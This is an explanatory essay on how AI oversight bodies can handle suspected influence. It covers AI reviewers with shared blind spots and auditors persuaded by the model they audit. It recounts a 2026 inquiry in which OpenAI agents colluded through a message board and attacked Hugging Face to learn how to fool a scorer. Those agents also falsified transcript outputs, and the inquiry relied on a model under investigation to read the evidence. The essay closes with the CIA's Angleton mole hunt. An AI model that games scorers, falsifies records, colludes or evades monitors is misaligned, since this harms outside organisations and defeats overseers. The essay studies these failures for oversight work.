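# How AI oversight bodies can handle suspected influence without paralysing suspicion

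## How overseers come to depend on the AI they assess

Overseers of advanced AI check whether the most capable models, and the companies that build them, are as safe as the companies claim. Company safety teams, non-profit evaluators and government institutes all do this work, and all now hand part of it to AI models, which read test logs, score results and draft the summaries people use to draw conclusions. The model reading the logs may come from the same company as the model being tested, or may be the same model. Overseers who work this way need to notice when something has distorted a result, while still believing sound results. Intelligence services have long had this problem with human informants, and the CIA and the FBI have made serious mistakes both by trusting bad informants and by doubting good ones.

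### Who checks, and what they check

An oversight body is any group that checks a developer's AI. The developer's own staff test a model before anyone outside the company sees it, and they monitor the AI agents working inside the company (models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools). Independent evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete unaided, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception. Evaluators have begun to look at companies as well as single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, covers a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

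Several governments have set up their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. In 2026 the two jointly tested the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI staff have also attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, to learn what gets past them. Such institutes do not necessarily have a regulator's powers. AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as voluntary collaboration.

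AI audits have no settled form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the released model and also the developer's computing hardware, information security, internal use of AI and safety decision-making. According to the paper, most outside assessment falls well short of this, relying on public information and public products. Developers that do give assessors more access usually do so under private contracts and have considerable influence over timing, scope and publication.

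In a June 2026 evaluation, for example, METR (2026) examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version with its guardrails off, the raw chain of thought (the running text in which the model reasons before acting), a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR gave the model a suite of software tasks. Its staff then had to establish how the model had succeeded, because it had cheated on some of the tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

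### Why auditors read with models

To find cheating of that sort, someone has to read the transcript, the log of everything a model wrote, ran and received during a test. Transcripts have become very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent had to research a machine-learning question and write a paper on it. The agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. If all of that were English prose, it would be nearly ten million words, or about four months of full-time reading for one person. Almost nine-tenths of it was in the delegated work, which a reader who followed only the main agent would not see.

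Transcripts are also hard to read. An agent may drop a strategy and return to it hundreds of pages later, and only a reader who knows the subject will see why that matters. In a research task, even the end product is poor evidence, since a polished paper can conceal invented data. Qualified readers are scarce, and as Pilditch and colleagues point out, their hours cannot keep up with the growing volume of transcripts and the pace of new models.

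Auditors therefore delegate the review of transcripts to AI models. CAISI (2025) could not manually review every transcript when it looked for cheating in its own evaluations, so its staff built a system around three reviewing models. Each model receives the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that particular test, and information about the intended solution, and returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported the cases with an average score of at least 5. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes open-source software that runs comparable checks over thousands of transcripts in parallel, and AISI has analysed almost 6,400 from its own tests. It is also now common for AI to monitor agents while they work, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats it as typical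 for one frontier AI agent to monitor another.

Some important conclusions rest on AI review of a model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), such a review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The judgement about whether GPT-5 was misleading its testers therefore depended partly on another model's interpretation of its reasoning.

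An analyst using these tools chooses the reviewing model, the scoring rubric and the unit of text to score, and each defensible choice can change the result. Pilditch and colleagues, who build one such tool, warn of "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Their software links every label to the place in the transcript that prompted it and records how far repeated or multiple reviewers agree. But agreement measures only consistency. Analysts can learn whether the labels are correct only by comparing them with known answers, which usually come from an expert's reading of a sample.

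### Four routes of influence

Suspected influence means there is reason to think that something other than the facts has shaped an audit result, intentionally or not. The influence can enter through the audit tool, the records, the person who reads the tool's report, or pressure on the people and organisations that carry out the audit.

An audit tool is any AI model or other software that auditors use to read, test, score or summarise. It can favour the assessed model without any collusion. Two models from the same family, with much the same training data, are liable to have the same blind spots, and a mistake that both make for this reason is a shared-model error. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which argues that auditors should grade independence instead of merely declaring it, shows how much this matters. If each model misses a fault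 with probability *p* and the misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². If the misses always coincide, the probability is *p*. When *p* is one in ten, one fault in a hundred gets past both models if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if the misses always coincide, the same as with no auditor.

A tool can also start out sceptical and then be persuaded. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an online essay, reports an experiment with 150 borderline cases in which one model had to justify a decision, such as certifying another model for release, on evidence that fell just short of what the policy required. A second model audited the decision, considered the first model's reply and gave a final verdict. In about 12 per cent of cases, the auditor dropped its objection although the reply contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and look only at evidence reduced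 this to 4 per cent. In the 25 cases that allowed no reply, the auditor never wrongly passed a decision. That is a small comparison group (at a true rate of 12 per cent, 25 cases would produce none about one time in 25), and the cases were deliberately borderline, so the 12 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary audits. However, the experimenter did not steer either model's argument by, for example, telling the first to mislead or the second to give way. Investigators saw something similar in real work when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that Sol often adopted the outlook of the agent it was reading about, though the investigators noticed no specific instance of lying.

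Altered records can defeat even an audit tool that works perfectly. The logs behind an audit usually come from the system under audit, and Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the agent, its provider or the company hosting it may be able to change them. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Records can also mislead without tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the measuring software's size limit. A digital signature on such a file would be valid, but it would cover only the first part of a document, and nobody would have seen the rest.

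A human reviewer with a sound tool and intact records may still believe a model's account of itself. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2 per cent. One agent marked a set of tests as converted, with a green tick, although it had deleted one that it could not convert. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These sessions were not audits, but auditors use programming agents to analyse their data. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may pick convenient examples and build a misleading story on them, with no sign of the mistake in the final output, which is all that a reviewer short of time sees.

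Pressure on auditors works through money, access and careers. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood informally that the company would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It still told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Such influence seldom requires a threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. The paper also examines three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, while Kenya's contributed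 data and later designed tasks but had no documented part in running anything, a position in which an institute can endorse a result it has no means of repeating.

The extreme case is a disloyal insider, an employee of the oversight body who secretly serves someone else. This person could choose the tool, edit the record and write the summary, and so use every other route at once. Robert Hanssen, a well-known example from espionage, worked in the FBI's counterintelligence division while selling its secrets to Moscow.

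### False alarms and misses

Anyone who looks for influence can raise a false alarm, by flagging a sound tool, record or person as compromised, or miss one that is compromised. A false alarm may deprive auditors of the only tool that can review the transcripts in time, or end an honest colleague's career. After a miss, the auditors issue a distorted result under their own name.

CAISI's scoring system illustrates why reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, since a test success that came from cheating is a kind of compromised record. Such scores rarely separate honest runs from dishonest ones cleanly, because some honest runs look odd and some cheating is hard to spot. In an invented example, 20 of 100 honest runs score 5 or more and 5 score 7 or more. Of 100 runs with cheating, 90 score 5 or more and 70 score 7 or more.

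| Cut-off | False alarms (of 100 honest runs) | Misses (of 100 runs with cheating) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 5 | 30 |

A higher cut-off removes 15 false alarms but adds 20 misses, because the two groups of runs overlap and the reviewers have learned nothing new about any run. To reduce both errors together, auditors need evidence that better distinguishes the two groups, such as the details of the intended solution that CAISI gives its reviewers.

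Estimates of a model's ability can depend heavily on which runs are judged to be cheating and how those runs are counted. METR's main measure of a model is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating as failure, its usual method, the estimate was about 11 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Under the usual method, every false alarm about cheating turns an honest success into a failure and makes the model look less capable than it is. Too little suspicion can exaggerate a dangerous ability, but too much can hide one just as effectively, so heavy suspicion is not automatically the cautious policy.

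### What the comparison with spying can bear

Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and countering hostile spies, has long had to manage these two errors. An intelligence officer's informant may be under the other side's control, and much of what the officer knows about the informant comes from the informant. Auditors who rely on a model's own summaries to assess its conduct are not much better placed. Secrecy makes the problem worse in both fields because the few people allowed to see the evidence have few colleagues to correct them. Nearly everyone under suspicion is loyal, but one mole, an employee of an intelligence service who secretly works for another, can undo years of work. The CIA's search for moles in the 1960s and early 1970s wrecked the careers of loyal officers, while Hanssen, a mole at the FBI, went undetected for some two decades.

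The comparison with mole-hunting breaks down because auditors can copy a model, put it back in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, concerns a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. No intelligence service could repeat a test on a suspected officer with a fresh memory each time, so mole-hunters have had to argue from a handful of ambiguous events. Withdrawing an audit tool on weak evidence is also much easier than dismissing a person, provided that the auditors have another tool available.

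Rerunning a model has limits as a check. Copies of a model share its flaws, so every rerun can return the same wrong answer. A model may also work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Reruns also don't make human reviewers, or any insider among them, easier to test. And auditors can rerun only the models a developer gives them access to. METR had no access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

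## The 2026 investigation that used a model under investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string as proof that it had broken in. The specified flaw does not allow this in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages, and some 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

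Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking in, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they tried to falsify their own transcripts for the same reason.

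The three outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They read the transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind some of the agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed the terms on 29 July. The investigators would have two days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. METR had already proposed questions similar to the first six for any such incident, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

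Two days were too short. The investigators started with about 80 selected transcripts, received some 200 more, and got the full contents of the message board only late on the last day. On a second visit, in early August, they drew 100 messages at random to test how much was missing. Fifteen concerned the attack, and when the investigators searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, they found three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the collection held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

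OpenAI then invited the investigators back for two more days in mid-August and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The new transcripts were chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators' software traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and linked six more to an agent in the collection. METR concluded that it now had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators could use this test to estimate how much evidence was missing without interpreting any agent's motives.

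Without the extra days, the report would have omitted the falsified transcripts and how the agents had divided up their work. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team learned of both only on the third visit.

### How far the investigators depended on Sol

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person reading full time would have needed more than 30 years to get through them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on Sol, and these agents often directed many sub-agents. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the filters that would have stopped Sol from handling hacking material. If OpenAI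 had refused any one of these concessions, the work would have been much slower or impossible.

The investigators had Sol search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or attacking Hugging Face. For each stretch of text, Sol listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read many messages and excerpts themselves, but Sol had usually picked the excerpts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days.

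Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack and for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the final delivery. Nearly all the others came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI called a highly persistent internal model. This model was shut away even from OpenAI's own researchers, so the investigators could not question it or test it on, for example, a task that it could solve. Sol's cheating in METR's June evaluation was another reason for caution. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR had detected more exploitation of tests by Sol than by any public model that it had evaluated with the same set-up.

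### Two charitable readings of one deception

A footnote in METR's report describes how Sol handled one episode. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft change to a private code repository at Hugging Face. The agent labelled the change as temporary network diagnostics.

An analysis agent found the episode and wrote it up without clearly stating that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed the omission and asked another analysis agent to review the case. The second agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. It argued that the attacking agent had approval from the message board and, for all the attacker knew, might also have had approval from the repository's owner.

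Neither excuse is convincing. The "board" was just the other agents on it, which had no authority over Hugging Face's code, and an agent with the owner's permission would hardly have needed stolen credentials and a false label. But someone who saw only the two write-ups might have thought the first was, if anything, too harsh. Both write-ups erred in the same direction, and a second opinion from the same model adds little if its bias is consistent.

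The investigators called the first analysis "substantially misleading", but said they had not seen either agent plainly lie and had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. They could tell that the analysis was misleading just by comparing it with what the attacking agent had done. To establish intent, they would have needed evidence of why Sol wrote as it did, and its habit of adopting other agents' outlooks was a possible innocent explanation.

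Some of Sol's other mistakes look like ordinary unreliability. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Neither error obviously benefited the agents under investigation. However, a search of the transcripts found that an attacking agent had considered a version of its code that would look less "suspicious", and an analysis agent argued that the word referred to an automated filter, not a person. That charitable reading may well be right, so the investigators could not assume the worst whenever Sol offered one.

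The investigators found no evidence that Sol intended to mislead them, but METR states that it cannot rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled it, and that it might not have noticed. Sol had knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity during the incident, and METR thought that reading about this might make Sol more inclined to collude. Greenblatt added that the team had no strong reason to expect the analysis models to sabotage the inquiry. The investigators kept using Sol with adjusted instructions, checked the most important claims by hand where they could, and published their doubts along with the findings.

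### What the falsified outputs mean for the evidence

Agents had partly falsified at least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7 per cent. Some entries in these transcripts show a command or a result that does not match what happened. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST".

This does not mean that 7 per cent of the evidence was false, because all the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests in otherwise very long transcripts, and were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. But 96 is a minimum, because Sol conducted the search and missed several cases that the investigators knew of from other work, including one by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsifications.

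Every known case was obvious, but this is also less reassuring than it seems, because a search is most likely to find obvious cases. METR responds that tampering without a trace would take much more skill than the crude tests it saw, so if agents had progressed from one to the other, some transcripts should contain attempts of intermediate skill. The investigators looked for such attempts and found none. The argument is good, though it relies on Sol to recognise them.

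The reasoning text in the transcripts helped investigators. The agents showed no interest in altering it, and it often made clear what they were doing. One agent, for instance, noted with excitement that its false output had worked. The agents' preparations also remained visible. These agents rarely seemed to consider deceiving human readers, and investigators cannot count on such help if a future agent sets out to do so.

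After such a discovery, a transcript's output is no longer enough to prove that something happened. An investigator needs confirmation from a source that the agent could not alter. For the technical details of the break-in, the METR team used timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and its transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. The message board was harder to verify. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. Records designed to reveal any later change might have allowed METR to do so.

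### Which findings depend most on Sol

The investigators could check some results against facts outside Sol's control, while others rested largely on its reading of what agents had meant.

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board | Analysis agents traced 100 random messages to their writers | OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of the test on a larger sample |
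| The order and timing of events | Software estimated times from clock readings in the transcripts | OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol labelled every transcript | General spot checks |
| 97 of 100 agents that joined at the peak wanted access to the scorer or information about it | Sol classified the agents' reasoning | No detailed inspection, for lack of time |
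| Agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans | Sol searched all transcripts | OpenAI researchers had the same impression |

The software's time estimates were accurate when tested against known clock readings. The investigators hid such readings from it about 139,000 times, and half of its estimates were within roughly 12 seconds. They could not check findings about motives in a comparable way. One search suggested that at least 20 per cent of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 per cent.

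The finding in the table's last row needs the most caution. Sol is known to interpret deception charitably and so tends to report little of it, which could produce this result even if the result were wrong. METR warns that its searches could have missed much stronger examples. OpenAI's own monitoring had also found nothing notable by then, but it was still under way, and OpenAI had an interest in the answer.

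### The criticisms and the replies

Critics objected that the inquiry would have failed if the models had been conspiring, since Sol, one of the models under investigation, was reading the evidence. METR largely concedes this and lists the reliance on Sol as a limitation. It argues that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. That is a convincing reason to use an AI model, but it does not explain why the model had to be Sol.

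The obvious alternative was a model from another company. METR names only Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same family and sorted messages by topic. It does not say whether the investigators asked to use another vendor's model or whether OpenAI would have allowed it. Commercial secrecy may have been an obstacle. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred, so it would probably have been reluctant to send whole transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. Setting one up would have taken time, which was scarce, but even a small sample read by a different model could have shown whether Sol's readings were unusually charitable.

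Other critics thought the scope too narrow. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The scope also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. One critic argued that the investigators should have refused to take part without the earlier records, because the agents' cooperation had begun before the main period of study.

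The case for taking part is that a limited inquiry can still establish basic facts quickly. According to The Decoder, METR's framework for such investigations includes a search for root causes, but METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could inform the public sooner. Here the limited inquiry established the scale of the agents' cooperation and uncovered the falsified transcripts. It could not show why the agents behaved as they did or whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, so it should not be cited as having answered either question.

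The most serious objection concerns OpenAI's control over the text. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It withheld, among other things, details of how the main model had been trained and used. It also commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. In their published statement, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

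Readers cannot test that statement without seeing the missing text, but they can compare it with what METR has disclosed elsewhere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to reveal this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. These cases suggest that a company's legal power over a report is a poor guide to how much it will remove, and that METR does publish statements that are awkward for a company when they are warranted.

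Influence can also affect what investigators choose to write. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have supplied access and tokens. The $400,000 in credits paid for work on this inquiry and was not income, but METR does need companies to let it in again. In a footnote, the investigators admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can allow for this pressure because the investigators disclosed it, but cannot tell which passages it changed. Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for longer periods, face the same pressure.

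OpenAI's involvement both weakened and strengthened the report. After reading early drafts that described how incomplete the data was, OpenAI provided a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back twice. Their most important discoveries came from those transcripts.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also announced an agreement with METR for an outside inquiry.

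Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, before METR's inquiry had properly begun, staff gathering material for it realised that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Like the METR team at OpenAI, Anthropic was relying on a model to judge the conduct of related models.

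As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents or said which AI tools it is using. Its two autumn reports on Anthropic (the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and the assessment of how much AI is speeding up research) cover other subjects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is not part of METR's inquiry either. It covers AISI's hacking exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic published it alongside a separate report by AISI.

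## How unchecked suspicion damaged the CIA, 1961 to 1974

METR's investigators could not rule out that Sol had deceived them, so they kept using it and checked what they could. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff from 1954 to 1974, had similar doubts about Soviet officials who offered to help the United States. He came to believe that nearly all of them worked for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and that the KGB had moles in the CIA to help it deceive the Americans. His search for moles confirmed only one, a minor agent who had already left, and damaged the careers of several loyal officers. Because of the same theory, the CIA confined a genuine defector for more than three years.

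Much of the evidence comes from people who thought Angleton was wrong. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (2011), by the CIA officer Barry Royden, relies on classified studies that senior colleagues wrote after Angleton left. One of these, John Hart's *The Monster Plot* (1976), takes its title from the critics' name for Angleton's theory. The agency's chief historian, David Robarge, warns in *The James Angleton Phenomenon* (2009) that much of what people believe about Angleton mixes fact and fiction.

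### Why suspicion was reasonable at first

Angleton learned counterintelligence in wartime London. British officers had identified almost every German agent in the country and were using many of them to send false reports to Germany. Codebreakers were reading German messages, so the British could see which reports the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. Angleton concluded that a large deception needs this kind of feedback. When he later suspected the KGB of running one, he assumed that its feedback came from moles.

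Communist services had carried out large deceptions before. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police controlled a supposed monarchist underground, the Trust, which attracted the regime's opponents and secret support from several Western intelligence services. After some years the police arrested its leaders. Between 1948 and 1952 Poland's security service did much the same with a resistance group called WiN, which had British and American backing.

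Angleton had also been deceived by his friend Kim Philby, who represented MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in Washington from 1949 to 1951 while secretly working for the KGB. According to Royden, Philby visited the CIA 113 times, and 22 of those visits included meetings with Angleton. Long lunches often followed, but no record survives of what the two men discussed. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963.

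By then there were other signs of trouble. Soviet authorities had arrested Petr Popov, a CIA source in Soviet military intelligence, in 1959. Two years later, information from a Polish defector exposed KGB spies in British and West German intelligence. Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the KGB had also got into the CIA.

### A defector with one true lead

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He knew of a KGB agent, code-named Sasha, who had worked for the CIA in Germany and whose surname began with K and ended in "ski". At first, he reported no other mole in the CIA, and he told his questioners that he ruled out a KGB agent as high as the agency's country-desk level.

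Golitsyn's lead was true, but he first identified the wrong man. CIA officers showed him a list of employees with Slavic names, and he pointed to Klibanski, the birth name of an officer by then called Peter Karlow. The FBI investigated and concluded in 1963 that Karlow was not Sasha. The CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. In February 1964 Golitsyn supplied further details that led to Igor Orlov, who had used the name Kopatskiy and was apparently a contract agent.

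Meanwhile, Golitsyn's claims were growing. In August 1962 he reportedly told the CIA that the hostility between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of his CIA questioners wondered aloud whether the hostility might be an elaborate Soviet trick. Golitsyn soon adopted the idea, so an officer's speculation became, in effect, a defector's testimony. Angleton also accepted the idea and was still defending it years later.

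Golitsyn also claimed that the Cuban missile crisis was a deception and that the British politician Harold Wilson was a KGB agent. Golitsyn met the CIA's director, John McCone, eleven times. When he returned from a stay in Britain in August 1963, Angleton's staff took full control of his case. Since Golitsyn had originally known of no mole except Sasha, Royden suspects that the later accusations were based on Angleton's own beliefs.

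### How the theory came to explain everything

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962, saying he needed to replace stolen money. He gave the Americans information that identified a KGB spy in the British Admiralty, and a CIA officer reported in an early cable that Nosenko had proved he was genuine. He defected in early 1964, soon after President Kennedy's assassination. Nosenko said he had been responsible for the KGB's handling of the accused assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, when Oswald lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. The CIA therefore badly needed to know whether Nosenko was telling the truth.

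Golitsyn said that the KGB had sent Nosenko to discredit him and protect its moles. Angleton agreed, as did David Murphy, who ran the CIA's Soviet division, and Tennent Bagley, one of the officers who had first questioned Nosenko. According to Royden and Hart, supporters of this theory could make almost any evidence fit it.

| Evidence | Ordinary reading | Reading under the theory |
|---|---|---|
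| The KGB let Nosenko travel to Geneva again in 1964 | It did not know that he had contacted the CIA | Moles had told the KGB, so he must be under its control |
| Nosenko vouched for KGB documents that a former officer had passed to the Americans | The documents and Nosenko were both genuine | The KGB had sent the documents, then Nosenko to continue the deception |
| Later KGB sources vouched for Nosenko | They confirmed his story | The KGB had planted them too |
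| Nobody except Golitsyn reported the master plan | There was no such plan | A secret part of the KGB ran it without telling ordinary officers |
| Other sources confirmed that two of Nosenko's friends might be open to recruitment | The friends were promising targets | The KGB was offering them as bait |

Even a source's execution did not settle whether he had been genuine. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, gave the CIA and MI6 valuable intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union executed him in May 1963. Angleton at first accepted him as genuine, but after Golitsyn read the case files, Angleton came to believe that Penkovsky was a plant too.

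Intelligence officers normally judge a report by whether independent sources confirm it. According to Hart's CIA study, the theory "shattered the whole basis for confirmation", because any source might be answering to the same Soviet authority. The theory's supporters exempted Golitsyn on the grounds that he was the only KGB defector who had reported the deception, so their main evidence for trusting him was the theory that his own testimony supported.

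Some of this reasoning was sensible. If planted sources give accurate information as often as genuine ones, accuracy is no reason to trust a source more, but it is no reason to trust a source less either. Yet in July 1964 the Soviet division wrote that independent reports about Vladimir Suslov, a friend of Nosenko's, supported its suspicion that the KGB was offering Suslov to the CIA. The reports would support that suspicion only if such confirmation were more common for planted targets than for genuine ones, and the division had no evidence that it was.

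Suspicion also cannot reasonably rise both when a story is confirmed and when it isn't. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a source is planted, and a 50 per cent chance that a second source will confirm the first one's story. If confirmation would raise the suspicion to 70 per cent, a lack of confirmation must lower it to 30 per cent, so that the two average 50. An investigator who would become more suspicious either way should have been more suspicious before asking.

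An AI auditor could make the same mistake by treating every clean test result as proof that the model recognised the test. That possibility is worth investigating, but the auditor also needs to name a result that would reduce the suspicion, such as clean behaviour in a setting the model showed no sign of recognising.

Angleton's group had no such standard. Bagley called his method "mirror reading", but Hart's team found no definition of it in thousands of pages of his division's papers. Royden also points out that Golitsyn held Nosenko's ignorance of the master plan against him, although a mid-level officer in Nosenko's part of the KGB would almost certainly not have known about such a plan even if it had existed.

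### Accusations drawn from the files

Golitsyn wanted the CIA to treat him as a colleague and let him search its files for moles. Angleton supported the request in July 1964. That October Golitsyn named five CIA employees as moles and told McCone that there could well be 30. The CIA gave him their personnel files and the related operational files. In November the CIA and FBI set up a joint investigation, HONETOL, named after J. Edgar Hoover and Anatoliy Golitsyn.

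Apart from the lead to Orlov, Golitsyn based his accusations on the CIA's files and his general knowledge of KGB methods, not on specific information he had learned in the KGB. Royden said at a 2012 conference that Golitsyn claimed there were as many as six moles in the Soviet division only after reading its officers' personnel files (proceedings published by Hoffman and Ostermann as *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*, 2014).

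An officer who worked against the Soviet Union would naturally have met Soviet officials, served in places such as Berlin and seen operations fail. A mole's file would contain the same things, so loyal officers could easily become suspects. Golitsyn had also decided in advance that moles must exist, because the great deception he believed in could not work without them, so he looked for the people who fitted best. In his mind, what the suspects shared was service in Berlin in the late 1950s.

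Richard Kovich, an officer in the Soviet division, became a suspect while Golitsyn was searching operational files for Sasha. The FBI found no grounds to open an investigation, but Kovich's career stalled. Murphy fell under suspicion although he accepted much of the theory. In 1966 his division held that Nosenko and at least 12 other Soviet sources were plants. Golitsyn apparently suspected Murphy partly because Murphy had refused him certain files. The FBI saw no reason to investigate Murphy in 1965, and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970, but Angleton still told the head of French intelligence that Murphy was a Soviet agent.

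The suspicion eventually reached Angleton. Clare Petty, a member of his staff who had accepted the theory, concluded that Angleton was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent, as Cram (1993) recounts in *Of Moles and Molehunters*. No good evidence supported this, and both Angleton's defenders and his critics reject it. But the theory gave Petty no reason to exempt him. A mole in Angleton's position would have been extremely useful to the KGB, and his long friendship with Philby looked suspicious.

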